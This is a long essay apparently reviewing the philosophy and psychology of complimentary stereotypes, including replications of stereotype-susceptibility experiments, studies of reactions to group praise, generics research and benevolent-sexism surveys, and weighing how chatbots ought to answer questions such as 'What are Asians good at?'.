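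Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, replies that the standard of evidence can depend on the moral stakes. The more a belief risks wronging someone, the more evidence a person needs before holding it. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject doxastic wronging altogether and point out two gaps in this kind of reply: the available evidence might meet even the higher standard, and a higher standard does not explain why the believer has wronged the person the belief is about, rather than reasoned carelessly.

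Basu's reply is also weaker for compliments, because less is at stake. Spencer, if mistaken, has thought badly of an innocent diner, while the woman, if mistaken, has overestimated her colleague's algebra. The whole argument depends on a strong feeling that the believer has done wrong, which Basu asks readers to grant in Spencer's case. Many people will not have that feeling about a compliment. The man of Hmong origin who told Pew that he didn't mind the model minority label evidently didn't feel wronged by it.

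The argument is also difficult to apply to chatbots. Spencer's belief is about one diner, whereas "Asians are good at maths" is not about any particular person, and philosophers disagree over whether language models have beliefs at all. Even someone who accepts everything Basu and Fabre say has a much better reason to stop a model from guessing a named applicant's talents from a surname than to stop it from answering "What are Asians good at?"

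### What a compliment suggests about other people

Praise of one group can insult another by comparison. Blum argues that a stereotype presents its trait as distinctive of the group, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. If 60% of all people are honest, and 60% of Swedes are too, then "Swedes are honest" is misleading, although most Swedes are honest. By the same reasoning, "Asians are good at maths" suggests that Asians are better at maths than other people, so the compliment also implies a criticism of everyone else.

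Strictly, the sentence doesn't entail that anyone is bad at maths. But if one group is above the overall mean, everyone else taken together must be below it. How far below depends on the group's size. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and averages *g* points above the overall mean, everyone else averages *gp*/(1 − *p*) points below it. Asian Americans are about 7% of the US population, so if they averaged 100 points above the national mean on some test, everyone else would average about 7.5 points below it. Asia has roughly 60% of the world's people, so if Asians worldwide averaged 100 points above the world mean, everyone else would average about 150 points below it.

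But listeners usually compare a group with particular people, not with everyone else taken together. The comparison is explicit in the phrase "model minority", because a model is something for other minorities to copy. Goguen notes that when a white man draws confidence from the idea that men like him are rational, women and people of colour bear most of the burden. A compliment can also count against the group that receives it. People have argued that women are unsuited to the military or to cut-throat politics because they are nurturing.

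A compliment meant to counter a stereotype can still imply an unflattering comparison. Hannah Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, discusses a test item for language models that reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The test's designers classed "soft" as the stereotypical answer and "determined" as the anti-stereotypical one. Devinney objects that "determined" may imply that girls need determination because they lack boys' natural capacity. This is one possible reading, but a reader who looks hard enough can find an insult in almost any compliment.

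The compliment that Asians are good at maths puts an Asian who is bad at maths in a different position from everybody else, because it is supposedly about him. People can treat him as an exception and keep believing the generalization, and he may then seem a less proper member of his group as well as a poor mathematician. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* describes this use of stereotypes to set standards for what legitimate members of a group are like. The stereotype can also do practical harm, as with the teachers Blum mentions who believe that Asian Americans are all good students and therefore fail to notice the ones who need help. An Asian who is good at maths can be harmed too, if other people attribute his results to ancestry and give him less credit for his work.

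The argument from comparison applies too widely. A table of SAT scores by ethnicity ranks groups far more explicitly than the generic does, yet Blum defends comparative statistics on income, health and schooling as vital for judging whether a society is just. "Why are Kenyan runners so successful?" implies that other countries' runners are slower, which has often been true over long distances. A critic of praise therefore has to say which comparisons are objectionable. The most plausible answer is those that suggest a difference in the nature or worth of the people compared. "Asians are good at maths" is more open to that reading than a table with a date and a defined population.

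A speaker can also cancel the comparison, for example by adding that plenty of other people are good at maths. But the more thoroughly a model does this, the less it tells the user about Asians.

### Accurate averages

Opponents of restriction can reply that some of these generalizations are true. The psychologist Lee Jussim is the best-known defender of the view that many stereotypes are accurate. He and his colleagues compare people's beliefs about groups with measurements such as census figures or school results, and report that the two often agree well. If a compliment matches a measured average, and telling the truth is not wrong, a rule against complimentary generalizations will sometimes forbid a model from doing something acceptable.

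Critics can accept the averages and still reject the compliment, because a group average is weak evidence about an individual. In OpenAI's SAT example, the Asian average in maths was 97 points above the white average. Suppose, for illustration, that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 120 points. If one student were picked at random from each group, the white student would have the higher score about 28% of the time. Someone who had to bet with no other information should bet on the Asian student, but a teacher who has seen both students' work has much better evidence and little use for the group average.

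The average also does not show what caused the difference, so it cannot support the claim that Asians have a natural gift. Jessie Munton's *Beyond accuracy* (2019) argues that accurate statistical generalizations about groups can still be flawed as knowledge. According to Basu, the flaw Munton describes concerns how widely people tacitly assume a figure applies. The SAT scores describe high school seniors in the United States in one year, and a reader who draws a conclusion about Asians in general has extended them to several billion people.

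Blum also objects to the common remark that stereotypes contain "a kernel of truth". People who hold a stereotype have often never seen the statistics, and the statistics rarely measure the trait in question. A test score, for example, is not the same as being good at maths. A trait can also be more common in one group even though most of that group's members lack it. If 20% of one group and 10% of another could solve a certain problem, the first group's success rate would be twice as high, but 80% of its members would still fail.

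Jussim's defenders could fairly answer that these objections apply to careless inferences, and that a model should not withhold a fact because some readers will misuse it. This is a strong reason to let models report group averages, but a weaker defence of "Asians are good at maths", which contains no estimate that could be accurate or inaccurate.

### Harming, wronging and being inaccurate

Opponents of restriction also object that if every imperfect statement about a group counts as "harm", the word no longer distinguishes a clumsy compliment from the taunts about a gay schoolmate that OpenAI's models refuse to write. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about "racism". Basu reports that Blum argued in 2002 for reserving the word for the worst racial wrongs, so that it would keep its force. Tommie Shelby replied that many small wrongs together can amount to oppression, and that using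 a strong word reminds complacent people of this. Basu sides with Shelby and says Blum later moved towards a broader use of the term.

Part of the disagreement over compliments comes from using "harm" to mean three different things. Harming people means making them worse off, for instance by causing them to lose a job or feel anxious. Wronging people means denying them something they are owed, such as respect or fair treatment, whether or not they end up worse off. Being inaccurate means getting the facts wrong.

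Any of these can occur without the others. A model that tells a user that Finns hardly drink coffee is badly wrong about Finland, but it hasn't wronged any Finns. Publishing a correct table of exam results may upset a pupil whose group did poorly, but it wrongs nobody. If Basu is right, the hermit's belief about Sanjeev wronged him even though it was true and did him no harm. All three can also occur together, as when an employer who believes that Asians are born programmers turns down a better applicant who is not Asian.

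Beeghly's *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping* treats disrespect and harm as separate reasons stereotyping can be wrongful. Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft use "harm" for both. When they find harm in a text that no reader believes, they are describing something closer to a wrong, on the definitions above. A developer who accepts their view should be able to say whom the model has wronged and what it owed them.

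A developer could instead object to a compliment only because it is inaccurate. The policy might bar the model from generalizing about a group beyond what the evidence supports. If a user asked what Asians are good at, the model would give results for defined populations or describe the stereotype as a belief people hold, without telling the user that the question was harmful. The same rule would apply to "Germans are punctual" and "Germans are humourless", so the developer would not have to decide whether either is a compliment.

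Cardiff University's *The Multiple Ways to Criticise Stereotyping* explains that a single counterexample does not refute a stereotype. Blum thinks many stereotypes are too vague to be false and calls them misleading instead. It would therefore be better for the policy to judge a statement by whether the model has evidence for it than by whether someone can refute it.

A policy on groups needs more than an accuracy rule. "Asians are good at maths" and "Asians are dishonest" both go beyond the evidence, but the second is far worse, and only harm or disrespect can explain why. An accuracy rule also wouldn't stop a model from giving an employer a correct average to use against an individual applicant. These limits matter less when a user asks for a compliment about a group, because the most certain fault in the compliment is usually that it claims too much.

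Supporters of restriction can still argue that compliments do damage in aggregate. Jules Holroyd's book *Oppressive Praise*, the subject of the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026), explores how seemingly positive appraisal can reinforce oppression. A chatbot that repeats one compliment to millions of people might reinforce oppression even if no single answer made a noticeable difference. This depends on how people react to such praise, which philosophers cannot establish by argument alone.

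## Experiments on people who are praised as members of a group

Psychologists have run experiments on how compliments such as "Asians are good at maths" affect the people they describe. Some measure how well people do on a test after a reminder of a flattering stereotype. These experiments are mostly small, and their results conflict. In others, people say what they think of someone who has just praised their group. Those results are much more consistent. Americans tend to like the speaker less and suspect them of prejudice.

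### Reminders of ethnicity before a maths test

*Stereotype susceptibility* (Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, 1999) provides the best-known evidence that a positive stereotype can help people. The researchers gave 46 Asian American women a questionnaire and then a 12-question maths test. One group answered questions that reminded them of their ethnicity, such as whether they spoke more than one language. A second group answered questions related to gender, such as whether they lived in mixed-sex housing, and a control group answered questions about neither. American stereotypes hold that Asians are good at maths and that women are bad at it, so the researchers expected the two reminders to have opposite effects. On average, the women got 54% of the questions they attempted right after the reminder of ethnicity, 49% in the control group and 43% after the reminder of gender.

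Nobody in this experiment received a compliment, since the questionnaire mentioned neither maths nor stereotypes. The main statistical test also reveals little about the benefit of a positive stereotype. The researchers tested for a trend, with the ethnicity group highest and the gender group lowest. The usual weights for a trend across three groups are +1, 0 and −1, which gives

(+1 × 54) + (0 × 49) + (−1 × 43) = 11 percentage points.

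The trend test doesn't use the control group's score, so the trend could be significant even if only the reminder of gender affected scores. The relevant comparison for a rule about praise is between the ethnicity group and the control group, whose scores differed by 5 points, or about half a question.

Two teams repeated the experiment in 2014, using the same test and preregistered plans. In *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014) tested 158 women from universities in the southeastern United States and found no significant trend. The trend was significant among the 127 women who knew both stereotypes, but the ethnicity group's accuracy was still not significantly higher than the control group's, although it got about one more question right. Most of the women took the test before reporting whether they knew the stereotypes, so the test could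 have influenced their answers and therefore who stayed in the analysis.

Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, avoided that problem by asking about the stereotypes beforehand. They tested 139 women at the University of California, Berkeley, and found no significant trend, either in the full sample or among the 106 who knew both stereotypes. The ethnicity group scored slightly below the control group.

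Among women who knew the stereotypes, those reminded of their ethnicity scored 8 points higher in one replication and 3 points lower in the other. The simple average is a gain of 2.5 points, less than a third of a question, and samples of this size cannot distinguish that from no effect. *Individual Differences and Stereotype Susceptibility* (Kato, 2014), a dissertation at Michigan State University, found that reminders of identity before a hard maths test affected Hispanic American women but not Asian American women. If thinking about their ethnicity helps Asian American women at maths, the benefit is probably small.

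### When other people expect success

A more explicit reminder seemed to do harm. Cheryan and Bodenhausen (2000), in *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, tested 49 Asian American women who all said doing well at maths was very important to them. Before the test, one group rated statements about their race, including "Overall, my race is considered good by others". Another group rated similar statements about gender, and a control group answered questions about themselves as individuals. The women reminded of their race got 71% of the questions they attempted right, compared with 83% in the control group.

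| Women in the analysis | Reminder of ethnicity | Accuracy after the reminder | Accuracy in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46, original experiment, 1999 | Questions about languages and family | 54% | 49% |
| 127 in the southeastern US, 2014 | Questions about family and ethnic involvement | 63% | 55% |
| 106 at Berkeley, 2014 | The same as in the southeastern US | 47% | 50% |
| 49 in the Midwest, 2000 | Statements about their race and how others see it | 71% | 83% |

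For the two 2014 experiments, the table includes only women who knew both stereotypes. Its sample sizes include the women reminded of their gender. The Midwestern women took a different test, so their scores cannot be compared with the others'.

Cheryan and Bodenhausen explain the contrast with the 1999 result by distinguishing private from public expectations. A woman who privately expects to do well may gain confidence, but if she thinks other people expect her to do well, she may worry about disappointing them, which distracts her from the maths. A question about languages leaves the expectation private, while a statement about how others see her race makes it public. The women who had thought about their race reported more trouble concentrating, although the evidence that this lowered their scores fell just short of significance.

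A 2002 experiment by Shih and other colleagues supports this explanation. They compared subtle and explicit reminders, and Asian Americans who received the subtle one did better. So both original findings could be true. But the replications cast doubt on the benefit of subtle reminders, and a more cautious reading is that explicit reminders may do harm and subtle ones have very little effect.

The evidence of harm is also limited. The groups in the Midwestern experiment had only 16 or 17 women each. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate the real effect. The questionnaire didn't mention maths either, and the researchers inferred that the women were thinking about other people's expectations. Statements about how others see one's race could also have reminded the women of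 discrimination, which might have distracted them for a different reason.

Asian American students may have good reason to worry about falling short. Cheryan and Bodenhausen cite an experiment in which graders marking a poor performance on a maths test gave Asian American students substantially fewer points than European American students who had performed identically. The stereotype can therefore lower a student's marks even if it doesn't affect how well the student does the maths.

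### Benevolent sexism and performance

Praise of women may also affect their performance. Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier (2007), in *Insidious dangers of benevolent sexism*, report four experiments in which benevolent sexism impaired women's performance on cognitive tasks more than hostile sexism did. In some of them, women learned what a recruiter thought of women and then took a problem-solving test as if applying for a job. In the fourth, intrusive thoughts about their own competence accounted for the women's worse performance.

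Much of this benevolent sexism was paternalistic, presenting women as needing men's help or protection. A woman who hears that may reasonably conclude that the recruiter thinks she is incapable, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of saying "women are naturally caring". The third experiment is more relevant because it also tested the belief that women have special qualities that men lack, which is much closer to ordinary praise. This impaired performance too.

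Dumont, Sarlet and Dardenne (2010), in *Be Too Kind to a Woman, She'll Feel Incompetent*, exposed 45 female Belgian students to benevolent, hostile or neutral comments. The benevolent comments led the women to see themselves as less competent, and to remember themselves as less competent in the past. Like the early maths studies, this experiment was too small, with only 45 women for three kinds of comment.

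These explanations resemble the theory of stereotype threat, which holds that people perform worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. In each case, worry is supposed to use up attention that the task requires. In 2018, Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts published a much larger experiment with 2,064 Dutch secondary school pupils, using a plan registered in advance. They found no overall effect of stereotype threat on girls' maths scores. Their result makes a large effect of worry in ordinary classrooms less plausible, but it doesn't refute Cheryan and Bodenhausen or Dardenne and colleagues, because it concerns a negative stereotype rather than a compliment.

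A developer should therefore not claim that telling Asian users they are good at maths will lower their scores or that it will raise them, because the evidence does not establish either effect.

### What people think of the speaker

The evidence that people dislike group compliments is stronger. *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (Siy and Cheryan, 2013) describes an experiment that Alexander Czopp published in 2008, in which African Americans overheard a white man call African Americans "unbelievable natural athletes". Those who heard the remark rated him as more prejudiced and less likeable than people who hadn't heard it. This compliment has a troubled history, much like Blum's example of Black Americans as good dancers, so people may not react this way to every compliment.

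Siy and Cheryan tested compliments about maths ability, among other traits. In their first experiment, 41 Asian American students born in the United States each worked with a white student who was secretly helping the researchers. The helper had one packet of maths problems and one of English problems, and always gave the participant the maths. For some participants, the helper first said, "I know all Asians are good at math". Those participants rated their partner more negatively, at 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.69 among those who heard no compliment. They also reported more anger, annoyance and offence, with an average rating of 2.81 compared with 1.74, though 2.81 is in the lower half of the scale.

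The speaker in this experiment also used the compliment to justify giving somebody the maths, and the word "all" made it unusually sweeping. Siy and Cheryan dropped "all" from their later experiments and tried other situations. They asked 111 women born in the United States to imagine a man recruiting volunteers or a colleague replying to an email. Participants disliked the speaker more when he called women nurturing or cooperative, but only by about 0.6 points.

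The researchers also tested whether people object to the trait or to the mention of their group. They asked 71 Asian Americans to imagine a remark such as "Asians are pretty hardworking" or "You are pretty hardworking". Participants disliked the speaker more, and felt more anger, annoyance and offence, when the remark was about Asians. They also worried more that the speaker saw them as interchangeable with other Asians. Siy and Cheryan call this depersonalization, and their analyses suggest it explains much of the dislike. Blum similarly objects that stereotypes hide the individual.

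Praising the individual does not always remove the suspicion. In another experiment by the same researchers, Asian Americans imagined someone telling them that they personally were good at maths, for instance. They rated that person as somewhat more racist than someone who made no such remark (2.50 compared with 1.67). They may have suspected that the speaker was relying on an unstated stereotype.

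### The insult people hear behind the compliment

Three years later, the same two researchers tested whether people who hear a compliment about their group also infer that the speaker holds negative beliefs about it. They asked 206 Asian Americans to imagine that a classmate had, for example, asked for help with a maths problem. Some versions included a remark that Asians are typically good at such things. Participants then rated how far the classmate would also think of them as cold, cheap, or bad at driving or English, among other things. The average rating was 2.37 out of 7 without the compliment and 3.73 with it, which is still below the middle of the scale.

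One possible explanation is that praise for a group's competence reminds people of the stereotype that competent groups are cold, which Fiske and colleagues describe. But the difference was just as large when the researchers removed the traits related to warmth, such as "cold" and "antisocial". Participants seem to have expected a whole set of stereotypes about Asians.

In an experiment with 106 Asian American men, some imagined hearing a compliment about Asians, such as "Asians are ambitious", while others imagined the same compliment about men. Those who imagined the compliment about Asians more strongly expected the speaker to hold negative beliefs about Asians, while the others more strongly expected negative beliefs about men. Since the compliment was otherwise the same, the group it mentioned must have caused the difference.

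The researchers also tested whether merely mentioning race had the same effect. In a staged meeting, a white student either told an Asian American participant that all Asians are good at maths or just filled in a form while saying, "I'm White, and you're Asian". Participants rated the student's prejudice at 4.13 after the compliment and 2.03 after the form. The researchers left out 21 participants because the student they met had delivered the compliment as a joke. Including them weakened the results, which suggests that tone matters.

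People judged a speaker who praised Asian Americans less harshly when he also rejected negative stereotypes about them. The researchers showed 116 Asian Americans a questionnaire that a white man had supposedly filled in, agreeing that Asian Americans are intelligent, hardworking and good at maths. Participants rated his prejudice at 3.44, but at 2.06 if he had also denied that Asian Americans are antisocial, bad at driving and bad at English. The researchers still advise against using such denials as a strategy, because listeners may take them as an attempt to look unprejudiced.

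All of these reactions came soon after a single remark, which participants often only imagined. Most participants were American students, and the experiments did not follow them for weeks to check for lasting damage. The results are good evidence that group compliments can irritate people and make them suspicious, but much weaker evidence of serious harm.

Alt, Chaney and Shih (2019), in *But that was meant to be a compliment!*, found that others can think less of Asian Americans and African Americans who confront someone over a positive racial stereotype. People may stay silent to avoid this judgment, so a speaker should not take silence as approval.

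### Differences in birthplace and self-image

Not everyone dislikes being praised as a member of a group. Siy and Cheryan compared 76 Asian Americans born in the United States with 80 born in Asia. Those born in the United States disliked a speaker much more if the speaker praised Asians (5.09) than if the speaker didn't (3.93). Among those born in Asia, the difference was not significant (4.43 and 4.14). Both groups felt equally lumped together with other Asians, but only those born in the United States seemed to mind.

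Siy and Cheryan attribute this to how people think of themselves. People with an independent self-image see themselves as separate from others, while people with an interdependent self-image see themselves as connected to others. To test this explanation, the researchers had 48 US-born Asian Americans spend two minutes thinking about either how they differed from their family and friends or what they had in common with them. Those who thought about differences rated group compliments more negatively (5.13 compared with 3.78).

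This experiment had only about 12 people in each of its four groups, and it used a brief reminder of identity, the same kind of method that gave unreliable results with maths scores. A follow-up gave results in the same direction, but it had only 33 people. The comparison by birthplace used more people, but Asian Americans born in Asia may differ from those born in the United States in many other ways, including how often they have heard the compliment.

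Culture also seems to affect how women react to praise. *Women resent compliments about communality at work* (2022), a Cornell University news release, reports research by Devon Proudfoot and others on how women react to being expected to be warm and cooperative. Proudfoot says these reactions depend on the culture women grew up in and its ideal of the self. The research links Western women's negative responses to a desire for autonomy. Proudfoot warns that complimenting women employees for being collaborative or socially skilled could backfire.

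A company with users in many countries can't assume that they would all react as American students do. Even people who object less to such praise may not enjoy it. In Siy and Cheryan's experiment, participants born in Asia did not like the speaker any better for praising Asians. These participants all lived in the United States, so the result may not apply to people in Asia.

### A chatbot as the speaker

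The speakers in these experiments were all people, real or imagined. No one appears to have published a version in which an AI system gives the compliment, so any conclusion about chatbots is an extrapolation.

The most obvious difference between these experiments and chatbot use is who hears the praise. In most of the experiments, someone from outside the group addressed a member of it. A user who asks a chatbot "What are Asians good at?" may not be Asian. If no Asian person sees the answer, nobody can feel lumped together by it or be distracted by it during a maths test, so any harm would have to come from what the user later believes or does.

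The user has also asked for the generalization, whereas participants in the experiments hadn't, and some of their irritation may have come from somebody bringing up their race for no good reason. The experiments therefore apply better to praise that a model volunteers. Suppose a student called Mei Chen asks a chatbot for help with calculus, and it replies that Asians are usually good at this. This is close to Siy and Cheryan's scenarios, and the student would probably dislike it. A developer has good reason to forbid such a reply, whatever it decides about users who ask for a compliment.

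People might take offence less easily at a chatbot because it belongs to no rival group and has no obvious motive to flatter or insult them. But they might resent a company's product for sorting them by race, and they could reasonably suspect that a model that praises a group has also learned insults about it. Users can object to a chatbot without worrying about their social standing, though they may not bother.

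Siy and Cheryan distinguish between an identity that someone else imposes and one that people claim for themselves, and note that identifying strongly with a group can increase self-esteem and a sense of belonging. Their experiments are about imposed identities, whereas a user who says "I'm proud to be Nigerian" and asks what Nigerians are known for has claimed one. The experiments therefore give a developer little reason to stop a model from joining in that user's celebration.

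## Experiments and surveys on people who hear the praise

If a user who isn't Asian asks "What are Asians good at?", the main risk is that the answer changes what the user thinks of Asians. Psychologists have found that some kinds of praise lead listeners to see a group as naturally different, and in one experiment praise made listeners more suspicious of the group's members. The most alarming results come from a few small experiments by one team. Larger experiments show that the wording of praise matters, but they concern comparisons between girls and boys.

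### A newspaper article about Black athletes

*The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes* (Kay, Day and colleagues, 2013) reports four experiments and one replication. Some participants read a fake newspaper article about a Harvard study of 14,000 Americans, in which Black people scored higher than white people on a test of athletic ability, even in childhood. Other participants read a similar article with an unflattering result, usually that Black people scored lower on intelligence.

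The first experiment tested whether people are less suspicious of praise by asking students whether the article they had read was biased. Seventeen of the 23 who had read about intelligence said it was, compared with 12 of the 27 who had read about athletics. In the second experiment, 48 students rated their emotions after reading. The article on intelligence upset them somewhat, while the one on athletics upset them no more than an article about the seabed.

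The third experiment, with 154 students, measured essentialism. In a seemingly unrelated survey, students rated how much nature, rather than upbringing, explained any differences between pairs of groups. Those who had read about athletics gave nature more weight in explaining differences between Black and white people, but not between other pairs, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 98 students whose beliefs they had measured weeks earlier.

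In the fourth experiment, 107 American adults read either praise of Black people's athletic ability, a claim that Black people are more violent, or a text about the seabed. They then rated how likely ten men, two of whom had stereotypically Black names, were to cheat or be involved in a crime. Participants who had read the praise rated those two men as more likely to do so than participants who had read the claim about violence or the seabed text.

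| Average rating, from 1 to 9 | After praise for athletic ability | After the unflattering article | After the seabed article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' negative emotions | 2.04 | 3.18 | 2.14 |
| How far nature explains Black–white differences | 6.04 | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| The same question in the repeat | 6.97 | 5.77 | 5.67 |
| Likelihood that men with Black names would cheat or offend | 5.27 | 4.49 | 4.43 |
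| Likelihood that the other men would cheat or offend | 4.74 | 4.53 | 4.38 |

Kay and colleagues' explanation is that people store the stereotypes about a group together in memory, so thinking of one brings others to mind. They argue that readers who notice that an article may be prejudiced try to hold those other stereotypes back, but readers who see only praise don't. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this explanation.

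The first three experiments also don't cleanly compare praise with insult, because they varied the subject as well as the tone. Research on race and intelligence has a notorious history, so students may have distrusted the topic rather than the unflattering result. A flattering article about Asians' intelligence might make readers just as wary. The comparison with the seabed article avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of reading about any racial difference.

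### How far to trust the result

All five main results were statistically significant, but only modestly, with p-values from 0.018 to 0.041. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually count anything below 0.05 as significant. With samples this small, five significant results would be unlikely even if the effects were real. If each experiment had an even chance of detecting its effect, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The true effects are therefore probably smaller than the published ones, and some may not exist.

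An independent replication would help, but there may not have been one. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online database of replication attempts, has no entry for the paper by Kay and colleagues. It does list attempts to replicate four other papers that the journal published in 2013, and all four failed. One of those papers, according to FORRT's *Communicating about others*, also concerned race-based impressions and later attitudes towards Black people. These failures don't show how a typical paper would do, because the database is incomplete and researchers often choose surprising findings to replicate, though Kay and colleagues' finding is also surprising.

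A review by Alexander Czopp, Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan concluded that positive stereotypes can have some good effects, but that they mostly have bad effects on relations between people and between groups, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). All three had run experiments of the kind they were reviewing, so their review is a useful summary of the field but not an independent check on it.

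If the results are correct, they are a problem for developers who want models to replace generics with statistics. The fake article contained a statistical claim, with a source, a sample and a standardized test, rather than a generic like "Black people are good at sport", and readers still moved towards a biological explanation. Kay and colleagues note that presenting the differences as findings from *Science* and *Nature* may itself have suggested biology. The detail about childhood probably did too.

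Answering "What are Asians good at?" with a table of test scores therefore may not prevent essentialism. Explaining the causes may help. For "Why are Kenyan runners so successful?", the request closest to this experiment, a model could discuss training, altitude and the money winners can earn, none of which implies that Kenyans in general are born athletes. Kay and colleagues did not test an article with such an explanation, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

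### Generics about an invented people

In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek published experiments on whether a statement's grammatical form encourages essentialism. They showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented people who varied in race, sex and age. Some heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same facts about individuals, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs".

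Children and adults who heard the generics were more likely to treat Zarpies as a distinct kind of person with shared, inherited traits. Parents who were led to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies also used more generics when talking about them to their children. Parents could therefore pass essentialism on to their children without stating it outright.

These experiments are better evidence about causes than Benitez and colleagues' study of parents' remarks, because the experimenters controlled which sentences people heard. The results support Leslie's philosophical claim that generics suggest an essential difference. However, the traits in the book were mostly odd rather than admirable, so the experiments are about generics in general rather than compliments.

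Because the researchers invented the Zarpies, participants knew only what the book told them. This ruled out the influence of earlier beliefs, but it also makes the result harder to apply. An adult who asks a chatbot about Asians has usually met some, and has probably heard the compliment about maths many times. One more generic should affect that adult much less than a child who is learning about a group for the first time.

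The experiments also compared generics with statements about individuals, which gives a developer some reason to prefer "Maryam Mirzakhani, who was born in Tehran, won the Fields Medal" to "Iranians are good at maths". They didn't compare generics with statements about averages, so they don't show that "Iranian pupils scored above average" would be any better.

### "As good as boys"

People often try to counter a stereotype by praising the group it disparages, but the wording can reinforce the stereotype. Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *“Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math” Implies That Boys Are Probably Better*, argue that such a sentence makes boys the standard that girls are measured against. Similarly, "zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "horses are like zebras" because people think of horses as the more typical animal.

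The first experiment tested this with 640 American adults, in five groups of 128. Four groups read a short summary of real research that had found no difference between girls and boys in maths. The summaries differed only in how they expressed equality. Participants then had to say either which sex is naturally more skilled or which has to work harder. The fifth group answered without reading anything. In a second experiment, another 640 adults did the same for verbal ability, where the stereotype favours girls. The table gives the share who said that the sex favoured by the stereotype had more natural ability or needed less effort.

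| Wording of the summary | Chose boys for maths | Chose girls for verbal ability |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

People who read that girls do as well as boys at maths favoured boys about as often as people who had read nothing (71% and 67%, not a significant difference). The sentence did not make the stereotype worse, but it cancelled the benefit of reading the evidence. Reversing the order of girls and boys in the sentence changed the answers substantially. Making girls and boys the subject together brought the maths answers close to an even split, as one would expect if people had no preference but had to choose.

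The beliefs were not strong. Chestnut and Markman weighted each answer by the participant's confidence, on a scale from −100 for girls to 100 for boys, and the average for maths without a summary was only 13.55. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have reported what they thought the writer believed. If so, participants still inferred from a sentence about equality that the writer thought one sex was better.

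Most people don't notice the implication. In a third experiment, 384 adults each rated whether a single sentence was biased, from −100 for "definitely not" to 100 for "definitely yes". Sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math" received an average rating of −44. A rule that relied on users or data labellers to report biased wording would probably miss such sentences.

The wording can also create a stereotype where none existed. Young (2021), in *Saying that girls are “just as good” as boys at maths*, describes a follow-up in which 288 adults read about made-up skills such as "thrupping". When told that girls were as good as boys at a skill, they inferred that boys had more natural ability. A similar experiment found the same pattern in 337 children aged 7 to 11, who heard about whistling and handstands on another planet. Doherty's student thesis, *“Girls Are as Good as Boys”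 Implies Boys Are Better*, reports that the effect disappears when people are explicitly aware of the wording. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, pointing out the problem could help.

These experiments are much larger than those of Kay and colleagues, and the follow-up found the same pattern with new participants and different skills. They also suggest a remedy, which is for a model to write "girls and boys do equally well at maths" while still answering the question in full. A refusal would leave users with their existing belief, which in the first experiment usually favoured boys.

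### Benevolent sexism across countries

Surveys can show whether flattering beliefs about women are associated with unequal treatment outside the laboratory. Peter Glick, Susan Fiske and their colleagues distinguish benevolent sexism, which includes such beliefs, from hostile sexism, which is open antagonism towards women, especially those who seek power. In their survey of 19 countries, published in 2000, countries with higher average scores on one form of sexism tended to have higher scores on the other, and each was associated with greater inequality between men and women.

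In *Bad but Bold*, Glick, Lameiras and colleagues (2004) surveyed 8,360 people in 16 countries and found that hostile and benevolent attitudes towards men were also positively correlated. National averages of both attitudes were related to gender inequality too.

An international team later repeated the work on sexism towards women in 62 countries, with usable answers from 29,518 people, most of them students. Participants rated statements from 0 to 5, including the benevolent "Women should be cherished and protected by men" and the hostile "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men". Countries that scored higher on benevolent sexism had fewer women in paid work and more acceptance of violence by intimate partners. Women in those countries also did a larger share of the housework, but their share was not related to hostile sexism scores.

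*Towards Gender Harmony*, a page from Anglia Ruskin University, reports that sexism scores were only 0.47 points lower than in 2000. Magdalena Zawisza, a psychologist at the university, helped lead the project. The researchers advise caution about the comparison with 2000 because they could not confirm that the old and new scores were equivalent in every country.

None of this shows that praising women causes inequality. Inequality could instead lead to the praise. Where few employers hire women, a wife depends on her husband's wages, and the belief that men should provide for women may be a response to that. Poverty, war or religious law could also produce both the beliefs and the inequality. The sample is smaller than it looks. A comparison between countries has 62 cases, not 29,518, and neighbouring countries with a shared history are hardly independent.

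A correlation between national averages also may not hold for individuals. Countries with more benevolent sexism could have fewer women in paid work even if, within each country, the people who hold those beliefs are no more likely than others to keep women at home. The researchers say their results can't establish cause.

Glick and colleagues also found that women endorsed benevolent sexism more in countries where men were more hostile, and in some countries they endorsed it more than the men did. The researchers call this a protection racket, in which women accept the promise of protection because men are also the threat. If the researchers are right, women's approval of a compliment is poor evidence that it is harmless. But the statement about protecting women is about what men should do, and "women are naturally caring" might not have the same associations.

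### Willingness to protest

Experiments are better than surveys at testing cause. In 2011, Julia Becker and Stephen Wright published four experiments on whether exposure to sexism changes women's willingness to act together against inequality. In the first two, with 99 and 92 participants, exposure to benevolent sexism reduced women's engagement in collective action, while hostile sexism increased it.

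Becker and Wright attributed the effect of benevolent sexism to the beliefs that relations between men and women are already fair and that being a woman has advantages. When they strengthened each belief directly in two further experiments, with 68 and 37 participants, women's intentions to take part in collective action fell. This is a sensible way to test the explanation, but 37 is a very small sample. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* has no entry for these experiments either, so they may also lack an independent replication.

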